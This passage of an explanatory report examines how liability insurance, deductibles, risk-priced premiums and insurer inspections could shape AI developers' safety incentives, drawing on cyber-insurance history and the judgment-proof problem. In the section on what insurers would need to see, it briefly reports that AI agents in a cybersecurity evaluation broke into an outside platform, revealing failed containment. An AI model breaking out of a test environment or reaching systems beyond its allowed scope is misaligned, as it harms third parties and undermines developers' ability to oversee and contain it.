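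AI developers could face the same problem, especially in lawsuits over new legal questions, where a good defence is valuable. They might then resist the high coinsurance that would make them more careful. A large developer could avoid the problem by running and paying for its own defence, which a doctor would find much harder.

### How the developer's share can leak away

A contract may leave the developer with a large share of the loss, but other arrangements can reduce that share or make it depend less on the harm.

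Legal costs can indirectly increase a developer's exposure to risk, because some liability policies pay for lawyers out of the same limit as damages. Suppose the invented developer's policy pays up to $0.4 billion above the $0.6 billion deductible, and defending a $1 billion claim uses $0.1 billion of that. If the developer loses, only $0.3 billion is left for damages, so a solvent developer pays $0.7 billion instead of $0.6 billion. If the developer can't pay the extra $0.1 billion, the victims bear that loss.

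Expecting a successful legal defence can weaken incentives even when the developer is solvent. If lawyers are expected to halve the damages to $0.5 billion, the $20 million safeguard saves even an uninsured developer only $20 million a year. The developer then no longer gains by buying it, although an incident would do as much harm as before. Trout warns that liability insurers sometimes consider spending on lawyers a safer investment than spending on accident prevention.

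Business partners can also take on part of the loss through an indemnity, which is a contractual promise to cover another party's liability. Suppose a cloud provider that hosts the developer's models agrees to repay half of what the developer pays under its $0.6 billion deductible. The developer's share falls to $0.3 billion and the safeguard saves it only $12 million, so the developer doesn't buy the safeguard. The partner could restore the incentive by checking the developer's safeguards and charging more when they are weak, but it would then face the same problem as an insurer. Indemnities that the developer gives its customers, by contrast, increase its share.

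A developer can undo a deductible most directly by insuring it. Suppose a second insurer covers $0.5 billion of the $0.6 billion deductible. The developer now pays only $0.1 billion after an incident, and the safeguard saves it only $4 million a year, so it drops the safeguard. The chance of an incident returns to 10%, and the first insurer's expected claims rise from $24 million to $40 million a year, even though its contract hasn't changed.

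Whether the developer gains depends on what the second insurer expects. If that insurer realises that the developer will drop the safeguard, it charges a fair premium of $50 million. The developer's total cost is then $84 million a year, compared with $80 million if it had kept the deductible and the safeguard, so a risk-neutral developer would not buy the cover. But if the second insurer wrongly expects the safeguard to stay in place, it charges $30 million and the developer's cost falls to $64 million. Buying cover from a captive, an insurer that the developer owns, would not shift the loss, because the same group would still pay.

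The first insurer can protect itself with a contract that reduces its payments if the developer has other cover. Parra and Winter note that insurers do this in practice. To avoid the restriction, a developer would have to hide the second policy, which Parra and Winter consider closer to fraud than to ordinary moral hazard.

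## Can premiums follow how safe a developer really is?

Premiums can follow a developer's safety only as closely as the insurer can observe it. If the insurer can see a safeguard and lowers the premium to match, even a fully insured developer has a reason to adopt it. Insurers can fairly easily measure how widely a company uses AI, and a few now test AI products before covering them. Judging the safety of a frontier developer is harder, because its models may change several times during a one-year policy.

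### How a premium restores the developer's stake

A risk-priced premium rises and falls with the insured company's own expected losses. The $20 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of the hypothetical developer's $1 billion incident from 10% to 6%, so an insurer that covers the whole loss expects to pay $100 million a year without the safeguard and $60 million with it. If the insurer charges exactly those amounts, the developer spends $20 million on the safeguard and saves $40 million on its premium, the same net gain an uninsured developer would expect.

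A fully insured developer buys the safeguard if its premium falls by more than $20 million, half of the $40 million the safeguard saves in losses. Cost-sharing reduces the discount the developer needs. With 25% coinsurance, a discount of just over $10 million is enough, because the safeguard also saves the developer $10 million a year in its own share of losses. That discount is about a third of the $30 million the insurer saves in claims. An insurer with only a rough idea of the developer's safety could therefore combine a modest discount with modest coinsurance.

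Exact pricing also works for several safeguards at once. With the containment measure in place as well, the insurer's expected claims fall to $42 million a year. The two measures cost $30 million, so the developer buys both because its total of $72 million is the lowest it can reach.

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that this gives insurers an advantage over regulators. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they explain that a regulator has to compare a safety measure's benefit with its cost before deciding whether to require it. An insurer only has to estimate the benefit and offer a discount, because each company knows its own costs and can decide whether the measure is worth buying.

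However, a premium can only reflect harm that the developer might have to pay for. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance without liability probably won't make companies internalise their costs. The comments appear on the Institute for Law & AI's website but do not represent its views.

### Past claims and observed safeguards

Insurers can base a company's premium on its past claims, a method called experience rating, or on features they can observe, such as its safeguards. Experience rating works best when claims are frequent. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that it has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. A large employer has some injuries every year, so insurers can learn a good deal from its record about how careful it is.

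An insurer learns much less from a developer's record. Suppose the insurer thinks the hypothetical developer is equally likely to have the safeguard or to lack it, and charges $80 million. The chance of five years without an incident is 73% with the safeguard and 59% without it, so after five such years the fair premium falls only to about $78 million. If an incident happens in the first year, the fair premium rises only to $85 million. Neither change comes close to covering the $20 million a year the developer would spend on the safeguard. The catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year, so it would almost never appear in the record.

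Past claims also involve older models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The insurer of a frontier developer would therefore have to base premiums mainly on what it can observe now.

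### What the insurer would have to see

Trout and colleagues suggest using two kinds of test in place of missing claims data. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in normal use, which helps the insurer estimate the probability of a loss. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave, which shows how bad a failure could be. For groups of agents working together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output to see whether the failure spreads.

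The insurer would also need the company's internal records, including logs of incidents and near misses, evidence that staff can quickly return to an earlier version of a system, and details of what each agent can access. Trout and colleagues propose running the tests about every three months and auditing all the controls once a year. Between tests, the insurer could track usage through data from cloud or model providers, much as some motor insurers track driving.

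Their report mainly concerns companies that use frontier models or build products on them, but a frontier developer can also cause harm before it sells anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) says the breach revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment. An insurer that watched only customer traffic could have missed both. An insurer would also need to know which models the developer runs internally, what permissions they have and how the developer contains them during tests.

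Weil thinks annual policies can cope with fast-changing models if certain events trigger repricing, such as a new frontier training run, the release for public download of a model previously available only through the developer's service, or capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated. The insurer could also correct the premium afterwards. Workers' compensation insurers already base the premium on an employer's estimated payroll and adjust it once they know the actual payroll.

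Matching premiums to safety depends on insurers having access, which developers may resist for security or commercial reasons. Weil expects insurers to charge more when they can't judge a risk, so a developer could lower its premium by giving them access.

### What goes wrong when insurers can't tell

Suppose one developer has the safeguard and another lacks it, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. Their fair premiums are $60 million and $100 million, so the insurer charges each $80 million. The careful developer overpays by $20 million and may go without insurance, since it is large enough to bear the risk itself. If it does, the insurer is left with the careless developer and has to charge $100 million. Because of this adverse selection, the market offers no discount for care.

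Trout and colleagues expect the problem to be serious for AI because similar products can carry very different risks. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely even though the models were similar in capability and age, and the differences seemed to come largely from their safeguards.

Price wars can also stop premiums from reflecting safety. An insurer that charges the careless developer only $60 million loses an average of $40 million a year. But in nine years out of ten it pays no claim and appears to make $60 million, and it has a 59% chance of going five years without a claim. Trout reports that some scholars suspect underwriters sometimes charge too little for risks whose claims arrive late, leaving the losses to their successors.

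Limited data makes such mistakes harder to spot. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out that the law doesn't require companies to report many kinds of AI incident. Sometimes AI's role also goes undetected. If an attacker uses a chatbot to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out.

In his 2026 reply to their argument, Trout says that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that testers can stress an AI system far more cheaply than a nuclear reactor. He adds that early nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, when the latest government report put it at one in 20,000, and that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. Their accuracy is encouraging, but reactors change slowly, and Trout himself considers the speed of change in AI a more serious problem than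 the missing history. He and his opponents both want developers to disclose more about risks and incidents.

Uncertainty also makes cover expensive. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover against AI catastrophes. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. If most of a premium reflects the insurer's uncertainty, a new safeguard may barely change the premium unless it also makes the risk easier to judge.

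### Do insurers make companies safer?

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways in which liability insurers regulate their customers. Risk-based pricing is one, and others include loss-prevention services and research. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have good commercial reasons to regulate customers. An insurer that finds a cheap way to prevent accidents can require it, charge less than its rivals and win customers. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps the money it saves by helping to prevent losses.

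Insurance for anaesthetists is one of the best examples of premiums following safety. Trout and colleagues describe how US insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records to identify safer practices, and how doctors who adopted them got premium cuts of 15% to 25%. In the 1970s about one anaesthetised patient in 10,000 died, and by the 1990s the rate was a tenth of that. The project is widely credited with a large part of the fall, although figures for a whole profession over two decades can't separate its effect from other improvements in medicine.

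Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two other legal scholars, argued in 2022 that such successes are less common than supporters suggest. In their view, insurance weakens customers' incentive to be careful, and insurers mostly restore only part of that incentive, which doesn't make anyone safer than they would be without insurance. They also doubt that insurers have enough motive to do more. As Trout recounts their argument, an insurer may pay to make a customer safer, and a rival may then offer that customer a lower premium.

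Trout's December 2025 paper tries to explain when each side is right. He says his employer, the AI insurance start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did not fund the research. He first asks how distorted companies' incentives are before they buy insurance. Companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, be caught in a race, expect a government rescue or underestimate the danger. Without these distortions, a company already takes the right amount of care, and an insurer cannot improve on it.

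Suppose the uninsured developer wrongly believes that the $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of an incident only from 10% to 9%. It expects the safeguard to save $10 million a year, so it doesn't buy it. An insurer that knows the true effect could cover the whole loss and offer a $40 million premium discount for the safeguard. The developer would then buy it, so insurance would have made the developer more careful despite moral hazard.

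Whether insurers realise this potential depends on four things in Trout's framework:

- **The policyholder.** Large companies can supply detailed information, and checking one of them costs less than checking thousands of small customers.
- **The risk.** Insurers work harder on large policies. Industry insiders told Trout that those with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Insurers have less success with harm that appears decades later.
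- **The insurer.** Specialists do better than generalists, and so do mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts premiums after inspecting plants.
- **The market.** An insurer with few rivals keeps more of the benefit of its safety work. But under a negligence rule it may resist better industry standards, because courts would then expect more of all its customers.

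Evidence from pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout reviews, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful and at best helped slightly. Cover for severe events, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

Trout finds strong distortions in frontier AI but doubts that insurers will correct them unless the government intervenes, so he proposes compulsory cover for catastrophes. He therefore accepts much of the sceptics' case, since he predicts that the market will do little for safety if left alone.

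Trout is more optimistic about crude pricing. Schwarcz and Wolff complain that cyber insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, so customers gain little by becoming safer. Trout replies that such premiums still discourage excessive activity. The earlier deployment example supports both points. If an insurer charged $8 million per deployment regardless of the developer's safeguards, the developer would make 2 deployments, the right number for a developer without a safeguard. But it would have no reason to adopt the safeguard that cuts the harm per deployment from $8 million to $5 million, so society would lose the much larger net benefit the safeguard makes possible.

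### Insurers or auditors?

Several US bills would have government-licensed private organisations check whether frontier developers meet safety goals. Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay these auditors. An auditor that wanted repeat business would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer safe would have to pay for the resulting harm.

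Supporters of private auditors often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and is paid by manufacturers. Weil answers that fire insurers backed the company at its founding in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. He thinks the present arrangement, in which manufacturers pay, works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they demand honest testing. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who aren't its customers, so customers have less reason to demand such testing.

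Schwarcz and Wolff, writing before Weil's essay appeared, make the main counterargument, which is that developers choose their insurers too. In cyber insurance, customers and brokers have pressed for light checks, and many insurers have kept using questionnaires for fear of losing business. Weil's argument depends on such insurers losing money, but the careless developer above could look profitable to its insurer for years.

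Even so, Weil's case is stronger for ordinary incidents, because a lenient insurer eventually pays for the losses, while a lenient auditor may not. He accepts that it fails for extreme catastrophes. An insurer that could never pay for one has no more at stake than an auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. He also says that bearing risk won't make insurers careful unless they have adequate capital and customers who share the losses.

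### What AI insurers test and price today

Premiums can reward a company for making its AI safer only if its policy covers AI, and insurers are expanding that cover in some places and withdrawing it in others. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 types of policy and exclusion, relying mostly on insurers' public statements, and found that fourteen explicitly offered AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, for example, and Armilla launched a liability product backed by the Lloyd's market in 2025. Meanwhile, US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to press reporting cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

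AIUC wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that insurers can use when deciding whom to cover. A report by Trout and colleagues compares it with three alternatives. Trout and two coauthors work for AIUC, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The last column of the table shows how each standard deals with hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems present as fact.

| Standard and publisher | Revised | Must systems reach a set test score? | Hallucinations |
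|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 (International Organization for Standardization) | Every few years | No | Not mentioned |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Every few years | No | Recommends safeguards |
| STAR for AI (Cloud Security Alliance) | Unknown | No | General check on outputs |
| AIUC-1 (AIUC) | Quarterly | Yes, in quarterly tests | Requires specific safeguards and outside tests |

AIUC-1 comes closest to supporting risk-priced premiums because it produces fresh scores that insurers can compare. But it covers agents that businesses deploy and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in those models, since one failure could hit many customers at once. Under such policies, a frontier developer's safety would hardly affect what its customers pay for insurance, and they would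 have little reason to reward a safer supplier.

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that multiplies the severity of an incident by its probability and by how much the customer uses AI. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses together, and adds a profit margin. They recommend discounts for better safeguards, similar to the discounts in other kinds of insurance, which reach 25% for cyber and about 40% for nuclear plants. A 25% discount on the hypothetical developer's $100 million premium would save it $25 million, just enough to pay for the safeguard.

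Loss data can't yet show whether any of this makes AI safer. Trout and colleagues describe such data as scarce and know of few, if any, public incident databases that record exact costs. AIUC's own analysis found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. AIUC calls the data too noisy for strong conclusions, and its analysis doesn't compare insured companies with uninsured ones.

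Even that comparison could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification and insurance. In car insurance, this self-selection can occur alongside an improvement in safety. Jin and Vasserman, whose work Trout cites, found that safer US drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount, and that those drivers became 30% safer still once monitored.

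## What does cyber insurance show about pricing safeguards?

Cyber insurance shows that insurers can make money for years without rewarding the customers who protect themselves best. In the late 1990s, many insurers inspected customers' systems before offering cover. They later switched to questionnaires to win business, and they required particular safeguards only after ransomware caused them heavy losses. Some of those safeguards probably do reduce losses, but claims data is more useful for identifying careful companies than for showing what makes them safe.

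### From inspections to questionnaires

Cyber policies cover losses such as lawsuits over stolen personal data, the cost of restoring systems and the income a company loses while it is offline. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) describes how insurers priced the first policies with almost no data. Ty Sagalow of the insurer AIG recalled that his team treated an attack that knocked a website offline like a fire. They asked technology executives how often such attacks might happen and how long they might last, and the result was "a complete guess".

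Even so, these early insurers rewarded safeguards. AIG took 25% off the premium for customers whose security passed an outside audit. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best-performing insurers spent up to 30 cents of every premium dollar helping clients avoid losses.

Competition ended this, as the profits in cyber insurance attracted more insurers and customers chose the ones with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest requirements. Woods, in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, adds that this competition kept better-informed insurers from using their expertise. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a study of underwriters, found that insurers also gathered almost no information about a customer between the start of a policy and its renewal, typically a year later.

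Insurers told US regulators that they had based their cyber insurance prices on surveys, competitors' prices, rates for other kinds of insurance, or guesses. They had no reason to change these methods, because claims were low relative to premiums. In 2018 the median loss ratio (the cost of claims divided by premiums) for US cyber policies was 35%, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance, according to figures from the broker Aon that Woods and Wolff cite.

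### NotPetya and the war exclusions

In June 2017, malware known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the global cost at roughly $10 billion.

The best-known insurance disputes over NotPetya concerned property policies, not cyber policies. A property policy may cover a cyberattack even though the insurer never priced that risk, which insurers call silent cyber risk. When the risk isn't priced, good computer security earns a company no discount.

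The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion and the food company Mondelez more than $100 million. Their insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts by a state. Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, and settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms. A New Jersey court ruled that the exclusion did not apply to the attack on Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in early 2024.

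Insurers have since narrowed what their policies cover. Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies starting in 2023. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report that many cyber insurers also exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and strictly limit how much cover they sell.

An exclusion leaves the loss with the company, which gives a solvent company a stronger reason to protect itself. But this only works if the company knows that the exclusion applies, and Merck and its insurers took more than six years to resolve who would pay. An AI developer with an unclear policy would not know how much of each additional dollar of loss it would bear until after the harm happened.

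### Ransomware and the new requirements

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to release them. Cyber insurers had built their business around lawsuits over stolen data, which mostly affected large companies. Ransomware gangs attacked companies of every size, and claims jumped in 2019 and 2020. The table shows the loss ratios of five large US cyber insurers, rounded from figures that Woods and Wolff took from regulators' reports. A loss ratio above 100% means that claims cost the insurer more than it collected in premiums.

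| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |
| Liberty Mutual | 63% | 39% | 23% | 30% | 95% |
| Hartford | 16% | 32% | 25% | 16% | 16% |

Woods and Wolff report that the median loss ratio for the biggest insurers rose from 23.4% in 2018 to 76.9% in 2021. The individual figures they list give medians nearer 25% and 73%, which is a similar rise. Hartford avoided the rise altogether, perhaps because its customers were safer, its underwriters were more skilful, or it was lucky.

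Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. They also became more selective. Some organisations found cover almost impossible to buy, according to *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by Marsh McLennan, which owns the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh identified 12 security controls and warned that a company lacking any of them was more likely to be turned down.

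Through three of these controls, insurers were trying to prevent attacks, detect them and limit the damage. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) asks for a second proof of identity, so an attacker can't get in with a stolen password alone. Endpoint detection software watches laptops and other devices for signs of an attack. Backups can let a victim restore its files without paying a ransom.

Insurers relied heavily on judgment when setting these requirements. One told researchers that after its losses in 2020 it had overhauled its approach to ransomware "from my understanding and not from real data". Some also began scanning customers' systems over the internet. One firm that warned customers about weaknesses ransomware gangs were exploiting reported a 65% drop in ransomware claims between April and September 2020, although claims could have fallen for other reasons.

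Loss ratios fell at most of the big insurers in 2022, but this doesn't show that the new requirements worked. If an insurer doubles its premiums and its claims stay the same, its loss ratio halves without any customer becoming safer. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted ransomware gangs.

### Do the required controls reduce losses?

Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often. Incidents included events that companies reported to their insurers but that led to no payment.

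| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically enforcing secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but very few companies lacked it. Marsh's *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments* puts the number of questionnaires in the hundreds. If there were 500, only 20 companies lacked hardening, and with an overall incident rate of 9.6%, a ratio of 5.58 means about nine of those 20 had an incident. If only five of them had, and the total number of companies with incidents were the same, the ratio would have been about 2.8.

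The figures for fixing software flaws suggest a different problem, because the ratio is lower for critical flaws than for high-severity ones. Critical flaws are more dangerous, so fixing them quickly should matter more. One explanation is that a company that fixes even the less dangerous flaws within a week is unusually well run and has fewer incidents for many reasons.

Companies that required MFA for remote logins, administrator accounts and their most sensitive data had fewer incidents, with a ratio of 1.44. But the ratio for MFA on administrator accounts alone was 0.85, which means that companies with this protection had more incidents. MFA is unlikely to cause break-ins, but companies that face more attacks may be more likely to adopt it. Marsh McLennan cannot tell which explanation is right, because it tested each control separately and relied on companies' own answers.

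*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities. In one of them, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication (MFA) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA has no obvious effect on whether a victim can recover its files, so it was probably a sign of better security in general.

The evidence that MFA protects individual accounts is much stronger. A Microsoft study found that it cut the risk of account compromise by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that some of this benefit disappears when a large organisation applies MFA inconsistently. Similarly, victims that had backups were about as likely to pay a ransom as victims that didn't, but victims that were able to recover paid less often, in 65% of cases compared with 84%. An insurer that asks only whether a company has backups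 may therefore reward companies whose backups don't work.

Insurers' data avoids some of these problems because it can combine actual claims with outside scans of customers' systems. The cyber insurer Coalition found that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim. At-Bay, another insurer, reported claims from 0.19% of customers that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers and 0.07% of those that used Google's cloud email. But the customers may have differed in other ways, and industry reports often omit details of their methods. Woods and Seymour, both affiliated with Coalition, conclude that the evidence is strongest for updating software promptly and exposing fewer systems. There are also technical reasons to believe that these measures prevent attacks.

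Their review also includes evidence that partly supports pricing by revenue. One study found that revenue was the best predictor of claims. In another, of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. Prices based on size may therefore reflect expected losses well, even though they don't reward safeguards.

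Newer data from Marsh covers thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). MFA is now so common that it is a weaker sign of how safe a company is. How a company uses a control still matters. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. This is better evidence than a yes-or-no answer, because risk falls as use increases. But Marsh also found 13% fewer serious incidents at companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach. Rehearsals mainly help after an attack, so careful management could explain much of that difference.

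An insurer that confuses the two kinds of control can lose money and leave the public no safer. Suppose AI developers with a safety certificate have a 6% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident and those without one have a 10% chance. The difference exists only because careful developers are more likely to get certified. An insurer charges $60 million a year for full cover with the certificate and $100 million without it. The invented developer, which has not adopted its $20 million safeguard, gets certified for $5 million and changes nothing else. It saves $35 million a year, the insurer loses an average of $40 million, and the chance of an incident stays at 10%.

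### Lawyers and missing evidence

Investigating claims could teach insurers which controls work, but the way they handle breaches makes this harder. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical specialists and 16 people from the insurance industry. After a breach, the customer calls the insurer's hotline, which is typically run by a law firm. The lawyers recommend investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hire them for the customer.

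The main reason is confidentiality. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand a company's internal documents, including a report attributing the breach to its failure to update software. Attorney-client privilege can protect investigators' findings that help a lawyer give legal advice. Most participants also discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or writing down recommended fixes, and some lawyers suggested edits that obscured the cause of the breach.

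*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers routinely refuse to share written findings with insurers because sharing them could forfeit legal privilege. An insurer can therefore pay for an investigation without learning which safeguards failed. Stricter liability could make this worse, since a company that might owe more in court has more reason to avoid keeping a record.

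Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping documents from a breach response confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved. In return, companies would have to disclose specific evidence about the attack. The interviews can't show how many later breaches better records would have prevented. Some practitioners also defended the insurers' lists, saying that investigators and lawyers who have already agreed on prices and contracts can start work quickly in a crisis.

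### A warning for AI, or a lesson insurers have learned?

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims data to find the best defences, reward companies for adopting them, and update their requirements faster than a regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this didn't happen. The market grew, but in their view it mainly helped companies pay for incidents and avoid liability.

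Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to do even less for safety than cyber insurance has. An AI system is harder to assess than an ordinary computer network, and experts agree less about how to make one safe. They predict that insurers will again price by company size and industry. They would rather have regulators require audits, tests and incident reports from the start. California passed the first US law on reporting data breaches in 2002, but a broader federal law on reporting cyber incidents followed only in 2022, and they don't want rules for AI to take as long.

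Trout replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring MFA and endpoint detection. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' worries with making MFA standard practice. Woods says ransomware opened the market to insurers that can price risk accurately.

The timing supports this reply, since insurers became stricter when their losses rose. But fear of ransomware also gave companies a reason to improve. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without insurance, and neither side offers such a comparison.

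Even if cyber insurers did make companies safer, they acted only after losing money. An AI insurer may not get the chance to act after a loss, because its first catastrophe claim could bankrupt it.

### How far the comparison carries over

Cyber insurers' models improved when the insurers began covering many small companies that used similar, off-the-shelf technology. The largest companies remained hard to model because there were few of them and each had built its own systems. Frontier AI developers are also few and build their own systems, which is another reason for insurers to rely on inspections. Insurers could afford to do so, since one that spent 30 cents of each premium dollar on prevention, as the best early cyber insurers did, would have $30 million a year from the hypothetical developer's $100 million premium.

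A single failure could also hit many customers at once. Companies depend on a few operating systems and cloud providers, and by January 2021 insurers were passing 46% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Similarly, a few developers supply the AI models that many businesses use, and those developers may share training methods and therefore flaws. An insurer worried about one failure affecting several developers would charge all of them for that risk, so each developer's own safeguards would make less difference to its premium.

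Cyberattackers change their methods as defences improve, which is one reason old claims data misled insurers. Only some AI harms involve such adversaries. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that AI can also cause harm by accident, and Trout expects AI risk to be less adversarial as long as AI systems aren't scheming against their creators. But people who misuse AI models also look for ways around safeguards, so a discount for a particular safeguard against misuse could become outdated as quickly as it did in cyber insurance.

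Cyber insurers were unprepared for ransomware even after two decades in the market, and AI insurers have no long claims record. The direct tests that Trout recommends could make up for some of the missing data, but only if developers can't avoid them by choosing a less demanding insurer.

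## What happens to incentives when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay?

When harm exceeds what a developer can pay, the excess doesn't affect its decisions. The developer spends too little on preventing catastrophes and takes on activities that aren't worth their risk. It can also move assets out of reach so that victims can collect less. Studies of polluting industries suggest that companies take less care when the law shields their assets, although the wish to stay in business restrains some of them.

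### The judgment-proof problem

Economic analysis of this problem began in the 1980s. Summers, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), modelled risk-neutral injurers who could not buy insurance. Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), added insurance and separated the effect on care from the effect on activity. In his example, someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm acts as if the accident would cost $30,000.

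The hypothetical developer has $50 billion, so it can pay for only a tenth of the $500 billion catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the developer's expected cost is $0.05 billion a year. It would pay for the ordinary incident in full, which adds $0.1 billion. The developer therefore bears $0.15 billion of the $0.6 billion in expected annual harm, and other people bear the rest.

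Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the catastrophe. It prevents $250 million a year in expected harm, so the public wants the developer to buy it. But the developer can pay at most $50 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only 0.05% of that, or $25 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy it.

The developer has even less reason to limit the size of a catastrophe. If it is strictly liable and uninsured, it pays for every dollar of harm up to $50 billion and nothing beyond that. An emergency shutdown system that cut the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion would prevent $0.4 billion a year in expected harm but save the developer nothing, because either event would take everything it has.

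Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that frontier developers have this problem. For scale, he cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

The same limit encourages too much activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, just because it could never lose more than its assets. Suppose a new product would earn an AI developer $0.2 billion a year but add a 0.1% annual chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The product adds $0.5 billion a year to expected harm but only about $0.05 billion to the developer's expected costs, so the developer launches it and society is $0.3 billion a year worse off.

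When a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, its incentive to take care weakens less under negligence than under strict liability, because a developer that takes due care is not liable for negligence. If courts treat the $0.1 billion safeguard as due care, buying it eliminates the developer's expected payment for the catastrophe under negligence but only halves it under strict liability. A developer would therefore buy the safeguard under negligence if it had more than $100 billion in assets, but under strict liability it would need more than $200 billion. The invented developer has less than $100 billion, so it would not buy the safeguard under either rule.

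A developer in this position has little reason to insure against the catastrophe. A fair premium for full cover would be $0.5 billion a year, and nine-tenths of it would pay for losses the developer would never bear. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral company with too few assets buys no cover, and neither does a risk-averse one if its assets are below a certain level. This is a central argument for making such insurance compulsory.

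### When limited assets make care cheaper

Limited assets can also push a company towards more care. Beard's *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) showed that an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much. Too much care is possible because spending on care reduces the money left for victims to collect.

Suppose a company has assets *A*, spends *x* on care and faces a chance *p* of an accident that would bankrupt it. It loses *x* for certain and, if the accident happens, the remaining *A* − *x*. Its expected loss is *x* + *p*(*A* − *x*), or *pA* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Each dollar of care therefore costs the company only 1 − *p* dollars, and in effect the victims pay the rest.

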